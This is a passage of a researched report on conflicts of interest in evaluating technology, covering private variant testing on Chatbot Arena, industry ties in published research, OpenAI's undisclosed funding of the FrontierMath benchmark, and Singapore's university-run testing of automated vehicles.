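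Real variants differ in quality, so picking the best one is partly a sensible decision. Suppose the true ratings of the 27 have a standard deviation of 20 points and σ is again 11. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 11²), or about 23, and the highest will be about 46 points above the group's average. Roughly 35 of those points reflect a real difference and 11 are luck. Singh and colleagues saw a larger gap when they entered two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059 with nine models between them. Meta's 27 variants may also have included versions of several models that were never competing for the same place.

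The paper's simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants. It drew variants' scores at random from a normal distribution centred on 1,200 points and recorded the highest. In the main text, testing 20 variants adds about 50 points, but a summary box gives about 100 points for ten. The first figure implies a standard deviation of about 27 points and the second about 65, so they cannot come from the same assumptions. The simulation shows that a company gains by choosing the best variant, but the size of the gain depends on the spread the team assumed.

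A "real" difference in these ratings may still mislead buyers, because it shows only that the site's visitors prefer a variant. The best-known example is Meta's Llama 4 entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had customised to appeal to human voters and which differed from the model the public could download. The organisers said in a statement, reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. They published more than 2,000 of the contests, added the downloadable version to the site and changed their rules.

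### Arena's reply

The organisers disputed most of the paper's claims. Arena called the simulated gain of 100 points irrelevant, saying the critics had chosen the spread of the variants arbitrarily. Its own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrived. The formula above gives about 14 points for the same case, so Arena's estimate is reasonable for equally good variants. Arena also argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. That argument depends on how well visitors' votes measure quality.

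Arena also pointed out, correctly, that the scores of the two identical models had overlapping margins of error. A gap of 17 points is about what chance would produce. But Singh and colleagues were arguing that a company allowed to choose between two such scores can publish the luckier one.

The two sides' figures for the share of open models were closer than they first appeared. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% and said the correct figure was 40.9%. The smaller figure covers only fully open-source models, whose developers release much more than the finished model. It leaves out open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, which anyone can download but whose developers may keep the training data and methods private. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for the first group and 29.7% for the second, or 38.6% together.

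Arena denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could submit as many variants as it liked if there was capacity, and that large laboratories submitted more because they built more. It also said that, counting image models, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. This weakens the suggestion that Cohere was shut out, although Cohere says it had run no private tests before its experiments for the paper. The policy also helped only developers who knew about it.

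The critics had called private testing an "unstated policy". Arena replied that it had published the policy on 1 March 2024. Each side was partly right. The version of the LMSYS policy updated that May explained that developers could test unreleased models under false names, get the results privately and withdraw. But it described testing one model at a time and did not mention that a company could enter dozens and keep the best. Arena implicitly conceded this when it promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that companies could test several variants.

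Arena rejected the 112% gain because the experiment used a fixed set of questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. That objection fairly limits the claim, but the organisers themselves designed ArenaHard to predict the site's rankings, and the two have a correlation of 98.6%. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the site's data help, but it cannot show how much a leading model's rating would rise.

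Finally, Arena explained that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, whoever had made them.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena adopted one fully and parts of others.

| Recommendation | Arena's later rules |
|---|---|
| Publish every private score and allow no withdrawals | Not adopted in 2025. Companies could still withdraw a variant and receive its score privately |
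| Limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, but at least 20% of contests must involve only public models |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quota. Arena reserves the right to retire models for reasons such as a newer version or a cheaper and better competitor |
| Choose pairs by statistical uncertainty | Sampling is "typically uniform", with adjustments such as showing new and leading models more often |
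| List every retired model | Adopted from 15 June 2025 |

The rules come from LMArena's mid-2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy*, Arena's later *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, and the policy that Arena last updated on 30 April 2026.

Arena also addressed the inflated rating at launch. It had previously listed a model once it had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing. In its reply, it promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in, but only if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. A later version of LMArena's rules marks any score based on private votes as preliminary until there are enough fresh ones. This is the most useful change for reducing the bias in the calculation above, but it works only if companies and journalists include the label when they quote a score.

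Private scores affect more than one company's rating. By April 2025, the site had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models, according to LMArena. If companies can withdraw poor scores, outsiders cannot tell how many attempts preceded a published good one.

### Fees from the companies on the leaderboard

In the March 2026 podcast episode *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, TechCrunch asked Arena's founders, Angelopoulos and Chiang, whether Arena could stay independent while taking money from the labs it ranks. The accompanying report had a blunter title, *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. The founders answered that Arena has "structural neutrality".

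Arena's structure offers some protection. Visitors vote without knowing whose answers they are reading, so a customer cannot buy their votes, and a published formula turns the votes into ratings. There is no evidence that any customer has paid for a higher place. Arena's customers also have less power over it than Facebook had over the institute in Munich, because a lab that stopped paying would still want a good place on the leaderboard. Arena's only direct competitor, Yupp, closed in March 2026.

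Arena's staff still control several things that blind voting does not protect, including how many variants a company may test, how often its models appear and when they retire. Sacra reports that Arena charges customers by the number of contests, votes and questions they use, so it earns more when labs test more. If private tests go through the paid service, the strict limit on them that the critics wanted could reduce Arena's revenue.

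When it raised its first funding round, LMArena promised developers "high-quality, real-world feedback" to help them improve their models. A lab that buys detailed data on visitors' preferences can use it to train its next model, which the same visitors will then judge. Even if Arena treats every entry identically, a lab with a large testing budget may climb the leaderboard faster than one without. Angelopoulos sees this feedback as a public benefit. In *$100M in eight months*, he told the site's users that their votes were "guiding AI towards your values".

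In October 2026 Arena began judging safety as well, releasing an Alignment Index meant to measure how AI systems depart from human values in actual use. A lab may want a good result on such an index to show regulators as well as customers.

### Openness before and after incorporation

The practices that Singh and colleagues criticised developed before Chatbot Arena became a company, when it was a university project funded by gifts. Meta tested its 27 variants a month before the founders incorporated. The company then put some of the rules in writing for the first time.

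In other ways the commitments became narrower. In 2024 LMSYS promised that the entire platform was open source, including the website, so that anyone could run a copy. By mid-2025 LMArena promised this only for the programs that evaluate and rank the models. LMSYS had also committed to involving the community in deciding any change to the evaluation process, while LMArena said only that community feedback had driven many of the changes.

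LMSYS promised to release 20% of its votes together with the questions and answers. From July 2025 LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, so that others could reproduce the rankings, but said only that it "may" share some of the questions and answers. Outsiders can check the arithmetic with the votes, but they need the questions and answers to find out whether visitors reward flattery or whether a model has learned to answer recurring questions.

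In January 2026 LMArena reported 50 million votes since the previous May and 145,000 open-source records of contests, equal to about 0.3% of the votes. The record count may leave out votes released without text. Two years earlier, Chiang and colleagues had promised to release 100,000 of their first 240,000 votes. The conversations now have commercial value, which they lacked when the site had nothing to sell, so the company has a reason to withhold them. It still publishes current and past leaderboards as a free data set.

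The mid-2025 policy also drops the question and answer about funding and conflicts of interest, though it keeps most of the others from 2024. The old answer had become untrue once investors bought shares, and the policy did not replace it. Readers could still learn about the investors and the paid service from the company's announcements, but not from the document that explains why they should trust the rankings.

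Incorporation also left less of the project subject to public-records law. Reporters could still request the University of California's records on its investment, but Arena, as a private company, did not have to release its emails with Meta or OpenAI.

Outside researchers could fill part of this gap, and in February 2026 Arena began offering them grants for independent research on AI evaluation through its Academic Partnerships Program. The grants may well produce useful work, but some of the academics best placed to audit the leaderboard could then be receiving money from the company that runs it.

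## Industry ties in published research and in AI benchmarks

The cases so far came to light through lawsuits, press reports and an audit by a rival. They are not a representative sample, so they cannot show how common such ties are. Several research teams have tried to measure this by counting ties in large numbers of published papers. The most detailed count covers social media research.

### Ties that readers could not see

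Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals for links between the 1,210 authors and four owners of social media platforms: Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. An author had a link if they had received a company's money, published with its employees or worked for it. The team searched a public database of scholarly work and the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships, then checked every funding and employment tie by hand against other sources.

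A paper counted as tied to industry if at least one author had a link recent enough for the journal's own rules to cover it. Those rules cover the previous three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*.

| What the team looked for | Share of the 295 papers |
|---|---|
| A company employee among the authors | 8% |
| A declared competing interest | 13% |
| Any tie that a reader could spot somewhere in the paper | 20% |
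| A disclosable tie in public data | 49% |

Authors disclosed their industry ties in fewer than half of the papers that had them. In 227 papers the authors declared no competing interests, but 42% of those papers had a disclosable tie.

The definition of a tie is broad. A biologist's study of Twitter would count as tied if she had written one paper with a Microsoft researcher two years earlier, though she might not consider that collaboration a competing interest. Collaboration was the most common kind of tie. But papers that disclosed their ties had a similar mix of funding, collaboration and employment to papers that did not, so authors were not simply overlooking one kind.

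The search also missed many ties. For the journal editors whose CVs the team could read, public data revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them. Consulting, shares and unrestricted gifts seldom appear in public records. The 49% is therefore probably an undercount, though some of the ties it includes are slight. Outsiders can't recheck the classification, because the team withheld its data to avoid identifying individuals.

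### A small group of well-connected authors

Only 21% of the authors had any tie. The share of papers with ties is much higher because a paper counts if even one author has a tie, and because authors with ties publish more. Authors with three or more papers in these journals probably had a tie, and those with six or more almost always did.

The team measured how concentrated the support was by adding up the years in which each company had funded or worked with each author. The average was 1.27 company-years per author, and the highest was 33. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. It is unclear whether company support made these people prominent or companies sought out people who already were. Either way, a regulator looking for a leading independent expert on social media would have few to choose from.

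Many journal editors and peer reviewers also had industry ties. The team identified 80 academic editors, who had handled 167 of the papers, and 34% of these editors had a disclosable tie. None of these ties appeared in the published articles. Of the papers handled by editors with ties, 11% were by the editors' own recent co-authors, while the team found no such case among independent editors. Among 82 peer reviewers who had let the journals name them, about 30% had a recent tie.

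Bak-Coleman and colleagues combined these figures to estimate that 80% of the papers had a company tie somewhere among their authors, editors or reviewers. They had found author or editor ties for 194 papers. For the other 101 they assumed two anonymous reviewers each, with ties as common as among the named ones. A rough version of the sum is:

chance that at least one of two reviewers has a tie = 1 − 0.7² ≈ 51%

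(194 + 0.51 × 101) / 295 ≈ 83%

This is close to their figure, but both figures depend on the named reviewers being typical. A reviewer's tie also may not have affected the paper. The 49% figure for authors is more reliable.

The team also sorted the papers into five groups by the sources they cited. Company ties were unusually common in work on how people share misinformation, much of it experiments with false headlines, and scarce in work on how the platforms themselves operate. One would expect this pattern if companies preferred research on the faults of users to research on the faults of their own products. In their 2025 essay, Bak-Coleman and colleagues had noted that Google, Facebook and Twitter all supported studies of labels that deter users from sharing undesirable content.

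Companies may have chosen to fund researchers who already worked on topics of interest to industry, so the uneven spread does not prove that company money changed anyone's interests. The team compared topics, not findings, so it has no evidence that the papers with industry ties reached wrong conclusions.

### Counting ties in AI research

AI researchers have closer links with industry, but estimates differ widely because each study counts something different.

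*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 58,687 papers on natural-language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, from the archive of the field's main association, the ACL. A program classified each author's affiliation as a company or a non-commercial institution. At least one author had a company affiliation in 27.65% of the papers, and every author did in 2.7%. The yearly share of papers with at least one such author stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018 and was more than a third in 2024. The share was highest at the field's most prestigious conferences, reaching 35% at EMNLP, compared with 18% at workshops.

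Bosten and Kleinberg treat every company affiliation as a conflict of interest. For judging product tests, this definition covers too much, because a company linguist who writes about grammar with a university colleague may have no product at stake. It also misses professors whose only tie is a company grant, a consulting fee or free computing, and these ties matter most when a university does the testing. The ACL does not require authors to submit a conflict-of-interest statement, and Bosten and Kleinberg suggest adding a short statement or a tick box to the paper submission process.

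*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), a better-known survey, used the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley to check for industry funding. It found that 77 had at some time received a grant or award from one of 14 large technology companies, 72 had not, and 118 had published too little information to tell. The survey's headline figure of 52% is the share who had received such funding among the 149 professors whose funding was known. The share among all 267 could be anywhere from 29% to 73%.

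The rate was lower at the two public universities, Toronto and Berkeley, than at the two private ones (45% against 58% of professors with known funding). When Abdalla and Abdalla added doctoral fellowships and past jobs, including internships, the share across all four rose to 84%. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, it was 32 out of 33. Some of those ties were probably many years old, and Abdalla and Abdalla did not argue that every tie had caused bias. They worried that people who spend time in a company's environment, on its money, may absorb its view of which problems matter. They compared technology companies with tobacco companies, which had funded research for decades to protect their image, but conceded that the comparison was imperfect and that they could not prove intent.

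Google has itself accepted that funding can bias research, according to Abdalla and Abdalla. It once questioned a campaign group's critical research because a competitor, Oracle, funded the group.

The survey is a poor guide to AI departments in general because it is more than six years old and covers only four elite universities. Later work counts papers instead. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) takes its data from the funders named in the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, public or non-profit bodies funded 51%, and 39% named no funder.

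Those shares are much smaller than Bosten and Kleinberg's, even for the same field. Between 2018 and 2022, about 11% of natural-language-processing papers acknowledged company funding, while over a quarter had a company author. Company employees probably seldom acknowledge their salaries as funding, so a paper written entirely inside Google could appear to have no funder. Gnewuch and Ruas describe their figures as a lower bound. Their database also lacked NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, and their data end in 2022.

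Company-funded AI papers also get more attention. By Gnewuch and Ruas's measure, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that social media papers with company ties had about twice the impact of independent ones, counting citations, news coverage and mentions in policy documents. Better data and larger budgets may explain the difference, or company publicity may. In both fields, policymakers are more likely to come across the research with company ties.

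Policymakers may not learn of those ties when academics advise them directly. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, examined a 2024 article in which 17 researchers called for AI policy to meet a high standard of evidence. Five of the 17 had company roles that the article did not disclose. One was a vice-president at Meta, and another was Ion Stoica, who later co-founded Arena. In October 2024 the article gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name the companies. Casper and colleagues opposed the article's position, so they had a reason to look for such faults, but the affiliations are easy to confirm and some were already public.

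### What sponsorship does to medical results

Counting industry ties does not show whether they change results, and the strongest evidence on that comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published in 2017 by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with other studies. Lisa Bero, one of its five authors, later commented on Michigan State's agreements with its professors' companies.

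The review reports its findings as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

| Outcome | Sponsored studies compared with others (risk ratio) | 95% interval | Papers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
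| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

Cochrane rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. The confidence interval for harms is so wide that sponsorship could have had a large effect or none.

Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments and followed them up as soundly as other studies, and were better at keeping participants and researchers from knowing who had received which treatment. The bias therefore seems to enter through decisions the checks do not cover, such as which treatment to compare a new drug with. Based on the last row of the table, it may also enter when researchers interpret their own results generously. Virginia Tech's press office similarly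 presented an uncertain result about Google's cars as favourable.

Siena and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, which covered 409 trials with company funding. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials that companies funded alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. This comparison can't show the full effect of sponsorship because it leaves out trials with no company money. Companies may also prefer to fund alone the products they are most confident about, which could explain part of the gap.

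### Why the medical figures may not apply to cars or AI

Researchers can measure the effect of sponsorship in medicine because the field produces many similar studies with known funders. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* makes this point about the Cochrane review, which drew on more than 8,000 trials. Most trial reports declare their funders, and trials within one area are often similar enough to combine. Nobody could do the same for self-driving cars in 2016, when the evidence consisted of two studies, only one of them funded by Google. AI papers are numerous, but their authors often don't have to declare their interests, and the tests change too quickly to combine.

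Sponsorship could have a smaller effect in these fields. A program can mark a mathematical answer right or wrong, which leaves little room for generous interpretation. Companies on the same leaderboard are also rivals, so their payments do not all favour one product, as a drug maker's funding of a trial of its own drug would. The more likely bias is towards companies that pay over companies that don't.

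There are also reasons to expect a larger effect in technology research, where companies have more freedom to choose what they measure. Medical researchers usually settle their measures before a trial starts, and in many areas they broadly agree on what counts. In an example from Bak-Coleman and colleagues, X studied whether notes written by users slow the spread of misleading posts. The study measured sharing only after a note had appeared, and found a useful reduction. Most of the sharing had already happened by then, so measuring total sharing would have shown a much smaller reduction.

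The 1.27 figure therefore should not be applied to vehicle or AI tests. The finding that ordinary quality checks miss the bias is more likely to apply to them, because sponsors in any field can influence what researchers choose to measure.

### FrontierMath and its undisclosed sponsor

The best-documented case of a sponsored AI benchmark involves a non-profit rather than a university. In November 2024, Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of original mathematical problems. Most of them would take a specialist hours to solve. Epoch kept nearly all of the problems secret so that companies could not train their models on the answers.

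On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, up from a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support. The first four versions had not mentioned the company.

More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for the FrontierMath benchmark. Early in 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, reported that many of them had not known who was paying for it. Epoch had made them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email or use common online editing tools. Many contributors had assumed that only Epoch would run the test.

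Epoch AI then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and the solutions to all but 50. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement.

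Epoch has given slightly different accounts of what it could have told the mathematicians. Tamay Besiroglu, then its associate director, wrote on LessWrong that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the funding, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. The later statement added that the contract did not stop Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. The accounts are consistent if Epoch could mention a company but not name it. By either account, Epoch could have told every contributor that an AI company was involved, but it told only some.

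The terms gave OpenAI an advantage even if no one altered a score. The obvious risk was that it would train its models on the problems. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to. One contributor replied that even a written promise would not reassure them much, because outsiders could not check it and researchers can train on test data without noticing.

Commenters on the forum also pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without any such training, by running the test on many early versions of a model and keeping the changes that raised the score. A competitor without the problems would have had to wait for Epoch to test a finished model. This would resemble private testing on Chatbot Arena. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this with FrontierMath.

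### What the 50 held-back solutions could prove

The 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked were meant to reveal memorisation, which would be the likely explanation if a model did much better on the other 250. But this set was not ready when OpenAI announced its score. Besiroglu replied as if it already existed, while Epoch's lead mathematician wrote on Reddit that his team was still developing it. He believed the 25% was genuine, but he could not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test.

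Even when complete, the set could detect only a large difference. Suppose a model's true success rate is 25% on both groups of problems. The standard error of the difference between its two scores is:

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 250 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points

Chance alone would produce gaps of up to about 13 points 95% of the time, so a model that scored 25% on the first group would have to score about 12% or less on the second before anyone could be confident that something was wrong. OpenAI also had the text of the 50 problems, so it could in principle have paid mathematicians to solve them. The set was still useful because it would have revealed whether a model had just learned the answers. OpenAI supported the creation of the set.

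### What Epoch changed

In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that OpenAI's sole access to FrontierMath had reduced confidence in its models' results. He promised that Epoch would own its future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access to them and tell all contributors who was paying.

Epoch put these promises into practice in its next mathematics benchmark, a set of unsolved problems. A program checks whether a proposed solution works, so there is no set of answers to leak. Epoch AI's announcement, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, opens by naming the funder, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Companies can pay to use the checking program, and Epoch commits to offering access uniformly and never exclusively. When the program accepts a solution, the buyer must tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed the problem. This makes a success hard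 to keep private, but companies apparently need not report failures, so outsiders may not learn how many attempts preceded a success.

Epoch's page for the original benchmark, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, now states that OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to a subset. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Outsiders could hardly have found those errors, because only 12 of the problems are public.

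OpenAI paid for a FrontierMath data audit in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. A company that helps pay to correct a test of its own models has a conflict of interest, since errors in the answers lower its scores. The results of what was presumably the same audit suggest that it did not favour OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), scores rose for all models, the rankings stayed similar and a model from a competitor, Anthropic, took first place.

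### Who pays evaluators, and on what terms

Epoch has kept working for the companies whose models it tests. Its clients since 2024 include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It publishes their names and the amounts of donations, but not the amounts of company contracts. It says it seeks full editorial independence over anything it will publish, and that it charges at least as much as commercial consultants so that donors do not subsidise companies.

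Most of Epoch's income comes from grants and donations, which makes it easier for Epoch to refuse a client's demands. One philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, has given it about $48 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch also discloses that it invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares, which gives it a financial interest in the industry's success, though probably not in any one laboratory's score.

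Public universities receive company support for research on technology too, sometimes as computing instead of cash. The Center for an Informed Public at the University of Washington has received funding and credits for Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Two of the four researchers who wrote the 2026 study of social media papers belong to the center, and they disclosed the support there. Credits create less of a conflict when a researcher can buy the same computing elsewhere, but only the company can provide access to its unreleased model, which gives it much more power over the terms.

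An evaluator can avoid that dependence by testing only models that are already on sale, as Epoch does for its public dashboard of results. Epoch therefore cannot warn anyone before a launch, and by the time it publishes, the company's own scores may already have shaped opinion. In 2025 Epoch was considering testing models before release, but it worried that confidentiality agreements would stop it from sharing what it learned.

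| Arrangement | What the evaluator gains | What it gives up or risks |
|---|---|---|
| A company commissions a benchmark, as with FrontierMath | Money and technical advice | Ownership of the problems, and control over when it can name the sponsor |
| A foundation pays and companies buy access on equal terms, as with Open Problems | Freedom to name its funder from the start | Some dependence on fees from the companies it assesses |
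| The evaluator tests models after release | No need for the company's permission | Any influence on the decision to release |
| The evaluator tests unreleased models under a confidentiality agreement | Early results | Possibly the right to publish them |

Refusing company money would remove the financial tie in the last arrangement, but researchers would still need the company's consent. Abdalla and Abdalla proposed laws that would force companies to let unaffiliated academics study their systems.

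## Nanyang Technological University as tester for the Singapore government

Singapore's *Road Traffic (Autonomous Motor Vehicles) Rules 2017* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2017) require a company to get authorisation from the Land Transport Authority (LTA), the government's transport regulator, before it tries an automated vehicle on any road. The vehicle must first pass a test at a centre run by Nanyang Technological University (NTU), a public university. The company therefore cannot choose its tester, unlike in the United States.

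Nanyang Technological University also houses Singapore's AI safety institute. In each role it works for a government agency, not for the company whose product it examines, but both agencies also want the industry to grow.

### The test centre and its circuit

LTA set up the Centre of Excellence for Testing & Research of Autonomous Vehicles (CETRAN) in August 2016 with NTU and JTC, the state's developer of industrial estates. According to LTA's press release *Launch of CETRAN and Test Circuit at CleanTech Park* (2016), now hosted by the digital ministry, MDDI, no international standard for testing self-driving vehicles existed, so the centre was to develop requirements for Singapore. NTU would run the centre for five years, lead its research and evaluate the prototypes. Companies could also use the test circuit to develop their own vehicles, so NTU would help write the requirements, evaluate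 vehicles and run the circuit where companies developed them.

The two-hectare circuit opened in November 2017, with traffic signals, a rain simulator and a zone that staff can flood. LTA installed seven cameras there and streams the footage to its monitoring system, according to MDDI's *NTU, LTA and JTC Unveil Singapore's First Autonomous Vehicle Test Centre* (2017). The regulator can therefore watch tests itself, whereas American highway officials mostly review the material that guardrail laboratories send them.

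### What a vehicle has to pass

LTA's *Autonomous Vehicles*, its guide for applicants, describes five stages for a company that wants to run vehicles with nobody on board.

| Stage | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Milestone 1 | Basic manoeuvres on a closed circuit |
| Demonstration | A drive at the intended site in front of stakeholders |
| Document review | A check of how the company will manage the service |
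| Remote operations assessment | A check of the staff and equipment that will control the vehicles from a distance |
| Deployment Readiness Assessment | Driving on the approved route over a period of time, with an operator on board who can intervene |

Milestone 1 resembles a learner's driving test. *How self-driving vehicles are tested before hitting the road* (Loi, 2025) describes a vehicle on the circuit that had to deal with a person on a zebra crossing, a jaywalking dummy and another standing in the middle of the road.

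Only companies that have run several vehicles in a similar service for at least a year qualify for these five stages. Other developers also start with Milestone 1, but on complex routes they must pass Milestone 2 as well, which adds simulation, harder manoeuvres and an on-road test. They keep an operator on board until they have passed Milestone 2, built up a good record and presented a realistic plan for a service.

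A company with a record abroad can therefore go driverless without taking Milestone 2. In that case, tests on the university's circuit provide evidence only about basic manoeuvres, and the case for removing the operator depends mainly on the company's earlier record and LTA's assessment along the route.

### Who sets the pass mark and who pays

LTA and CETRAN wrote the assessments together, with advice from the Traffic Police. Accounts of who decides the result differ. The Star's *Over 50 driverless vehicles approved for trials on S'pore's roads* (2022) described CETRAN as having certified more than 40 vehicles. But *Autonomous vehicles must pass safety test before being allowed in trial areas* (Lam, 2018), a letter from an LTA director, stated that LTA and the Traffic Police jointly administered the assessment at the centre. When the Chinese delivery company Neolix passed in November 2026,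 LTA granted the approval, according to *China autonomous logistics company Neolix gets nod for road testing in Singapore* (Wong, 2026). LTA therefore makes the formal decision, but it is unclear how far it relies on the judgement of the university's staff.

The pass marks for Singapore's Deployment Readiness Assessment are not public. In May 2026 a member of parliament, Alex Yeo, asked for its specific, quantifiable standards. The acting transport minister replied that vehicles had to cover "sufficient distance" on the route without a safety operator needing to intervene, and to handle various traffic situations, but he gave no figures (Siow, 2026, *LTA's Quantifiable Safety Metrics and AV Standards Governing AI Decision-Making*). Researchers at Michigan's Mcity published their method and pass rule, which makes their test easier for an outsider to assess, but it is voluntary, while Singapore's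 is compulsory.

Distance without intervention is also an imperfect measure, because safety operators decide when to take over. A company whose operators wait longer will record longer distances, but its tests will be less safe. There is no evidence that any company has done this. LTA could check for it in the data recorders that every vehicle must carry, but outsiders cannot.

The funding is harder to trace than the decisions. LTA and JTC developed the original circuit, but the founding announcement gives no sums for it or for the university's five-year agreement. LTA's guide for applicants lists no fee and does not state who pays for a test. Even if the companies pay, they have little leverage, because the test is compulsory and they cannot take it at another track. CETRAN depends more on LTA than on any other customer.

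### The bus that the university helped to build

NTU developed an automated vehicle and tested it at its own test centre. In March 2019 the university and Volvo unveiled a 12-metre electric bus with room for almost 80 passengers. According to Volvo Buses' *NTU Singapore and Volvo unveil world's first full size, autonomous electric bus*, NTU researchers had developed the AI system that ran the sensors and steered the bus through traffic. The bus had already undergone preliminary testing at CETRAN, which "NTU scientists" operated. NTU (2019) declared it ready for trials on real roads.

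The university's energy research institute, ERI@N, leads CETRAN, according to NTU's *Centre of Excellence for Testing & Research of Autonomous Vehicles*. ERI@N's vehicle team also worked on the Volvo bus's software, and NTU said it was "extremely proud" of the result. There had been a similar plan before the Volvo bus. In *Opening Address by Minister Khaw Boon Wan*, given at the circuit's opening, Khaw (2017), then transport minister, announced that ERI@N and the engineering company ST Kinetics would begin trials of their own automated bus there the following year.

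NTU says on its CETRAN page that the centre "does not directly develop new technologies" for automated vehicles. This divides the work between teams but is not a firewall, because someone who wrote the bus's software might still be allowed to help run its tests or discuss a doubtful result with the colleague judging it. The launch announcements of 2016 and 2017, LTA's guide for applicants and the joint release on the bus contain no rule on either point, though an internal rule may exist. Most of the American laboratories that could crash-test their parent organisations' guardrails had the same gap.

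LTA could not act as the neutral outsider either, because the bus came out of its joint project with NTU to develop automated buses. In the 2019 release, Lam welcomed the bus on LTA's behalf as a milestone, four months after his letter had assured the public that LTA's tests were rigorous. The bus operator SMRT was also a partner in the trial, and was to play "a key role in determining the roadworthiness" of automated vehicles on public roads. The Traffic Police seem to be the only body involved in judging the bus that did not help create it.

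The consequences were probably limited, because the bus was a research prototype and LTA then required a trained safety driver on every trial vehicle. It is unclear whether the preliminary rounds included the official Milestone 1 test. LTA also seems not to have rushed its own project. Khaw had planned to pilot automated buses in three new districts from 2022. In February 2023, Chee (2023), in *Oral Reply by Senior Minister of State for Finance and Transport*, told parliament that the technology needed more development for local conditions, "particularly in public transport". LTA (2025) did not announce a contract to pilot automated buses on two public routes, with an option to buy up to 14 more, until October 2025. However, the delay may just mean that the buses would not have been ready under any test, strict or lenient.

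### What the public learns

Chee also told parliament that 43 vehicles had passed Milestone 1 by 27 January 2023 and that one had passed Milestone 2. He did not say how many had tried or how many attempts they made, so the 43 passes do not show how hard the test is or whether some vehicles needed more attempts than others.

News of individual results tends to come from the companies that passed. Neolix announced its approval, as did the transport company ComfortDelGro, whose chief executive said in December 2025 that its vehicles had met "stringent standards" (Fortune, 2025). A company that failed would have no reason to issue a press release. The public record therefore consists largely of passes, so results are published selectively even if nobody planned it.

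About five weeks after that announcement, a ComfortDelGro vehicle hit a road divider in the Punggol district. LTA (2026) said that the safety officer on board had not completed a manoeuvre in time. It imposed a "safety timeout", reviewed with the company when officers should take over from the vehicle, and let the company resume on 30 January. One collision is weak evidence about the quality of Milestone 1, a test of basic manoeuvres, and LTA published its account within two weeks. But only LTA and the company took part in the review.

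In December 2026 LTA began publishing a quarterly report on automated vehicles, which it said would support an "evidence-based and data-driven understanding" of their performance. Xinhua's *Singapore's autonomous vehicles travel 189,300 km in first 9 months of 2026* (2026) reports that 30 approved vehicles provided 35,600 passenger rides between January and September, and that none was in a traffic incident that injured or killed anyone. LTA's report also covered seven incidents since July. LTA found the automated vehicles not at fault in two of them and was working with the operators on corrections after the other five.

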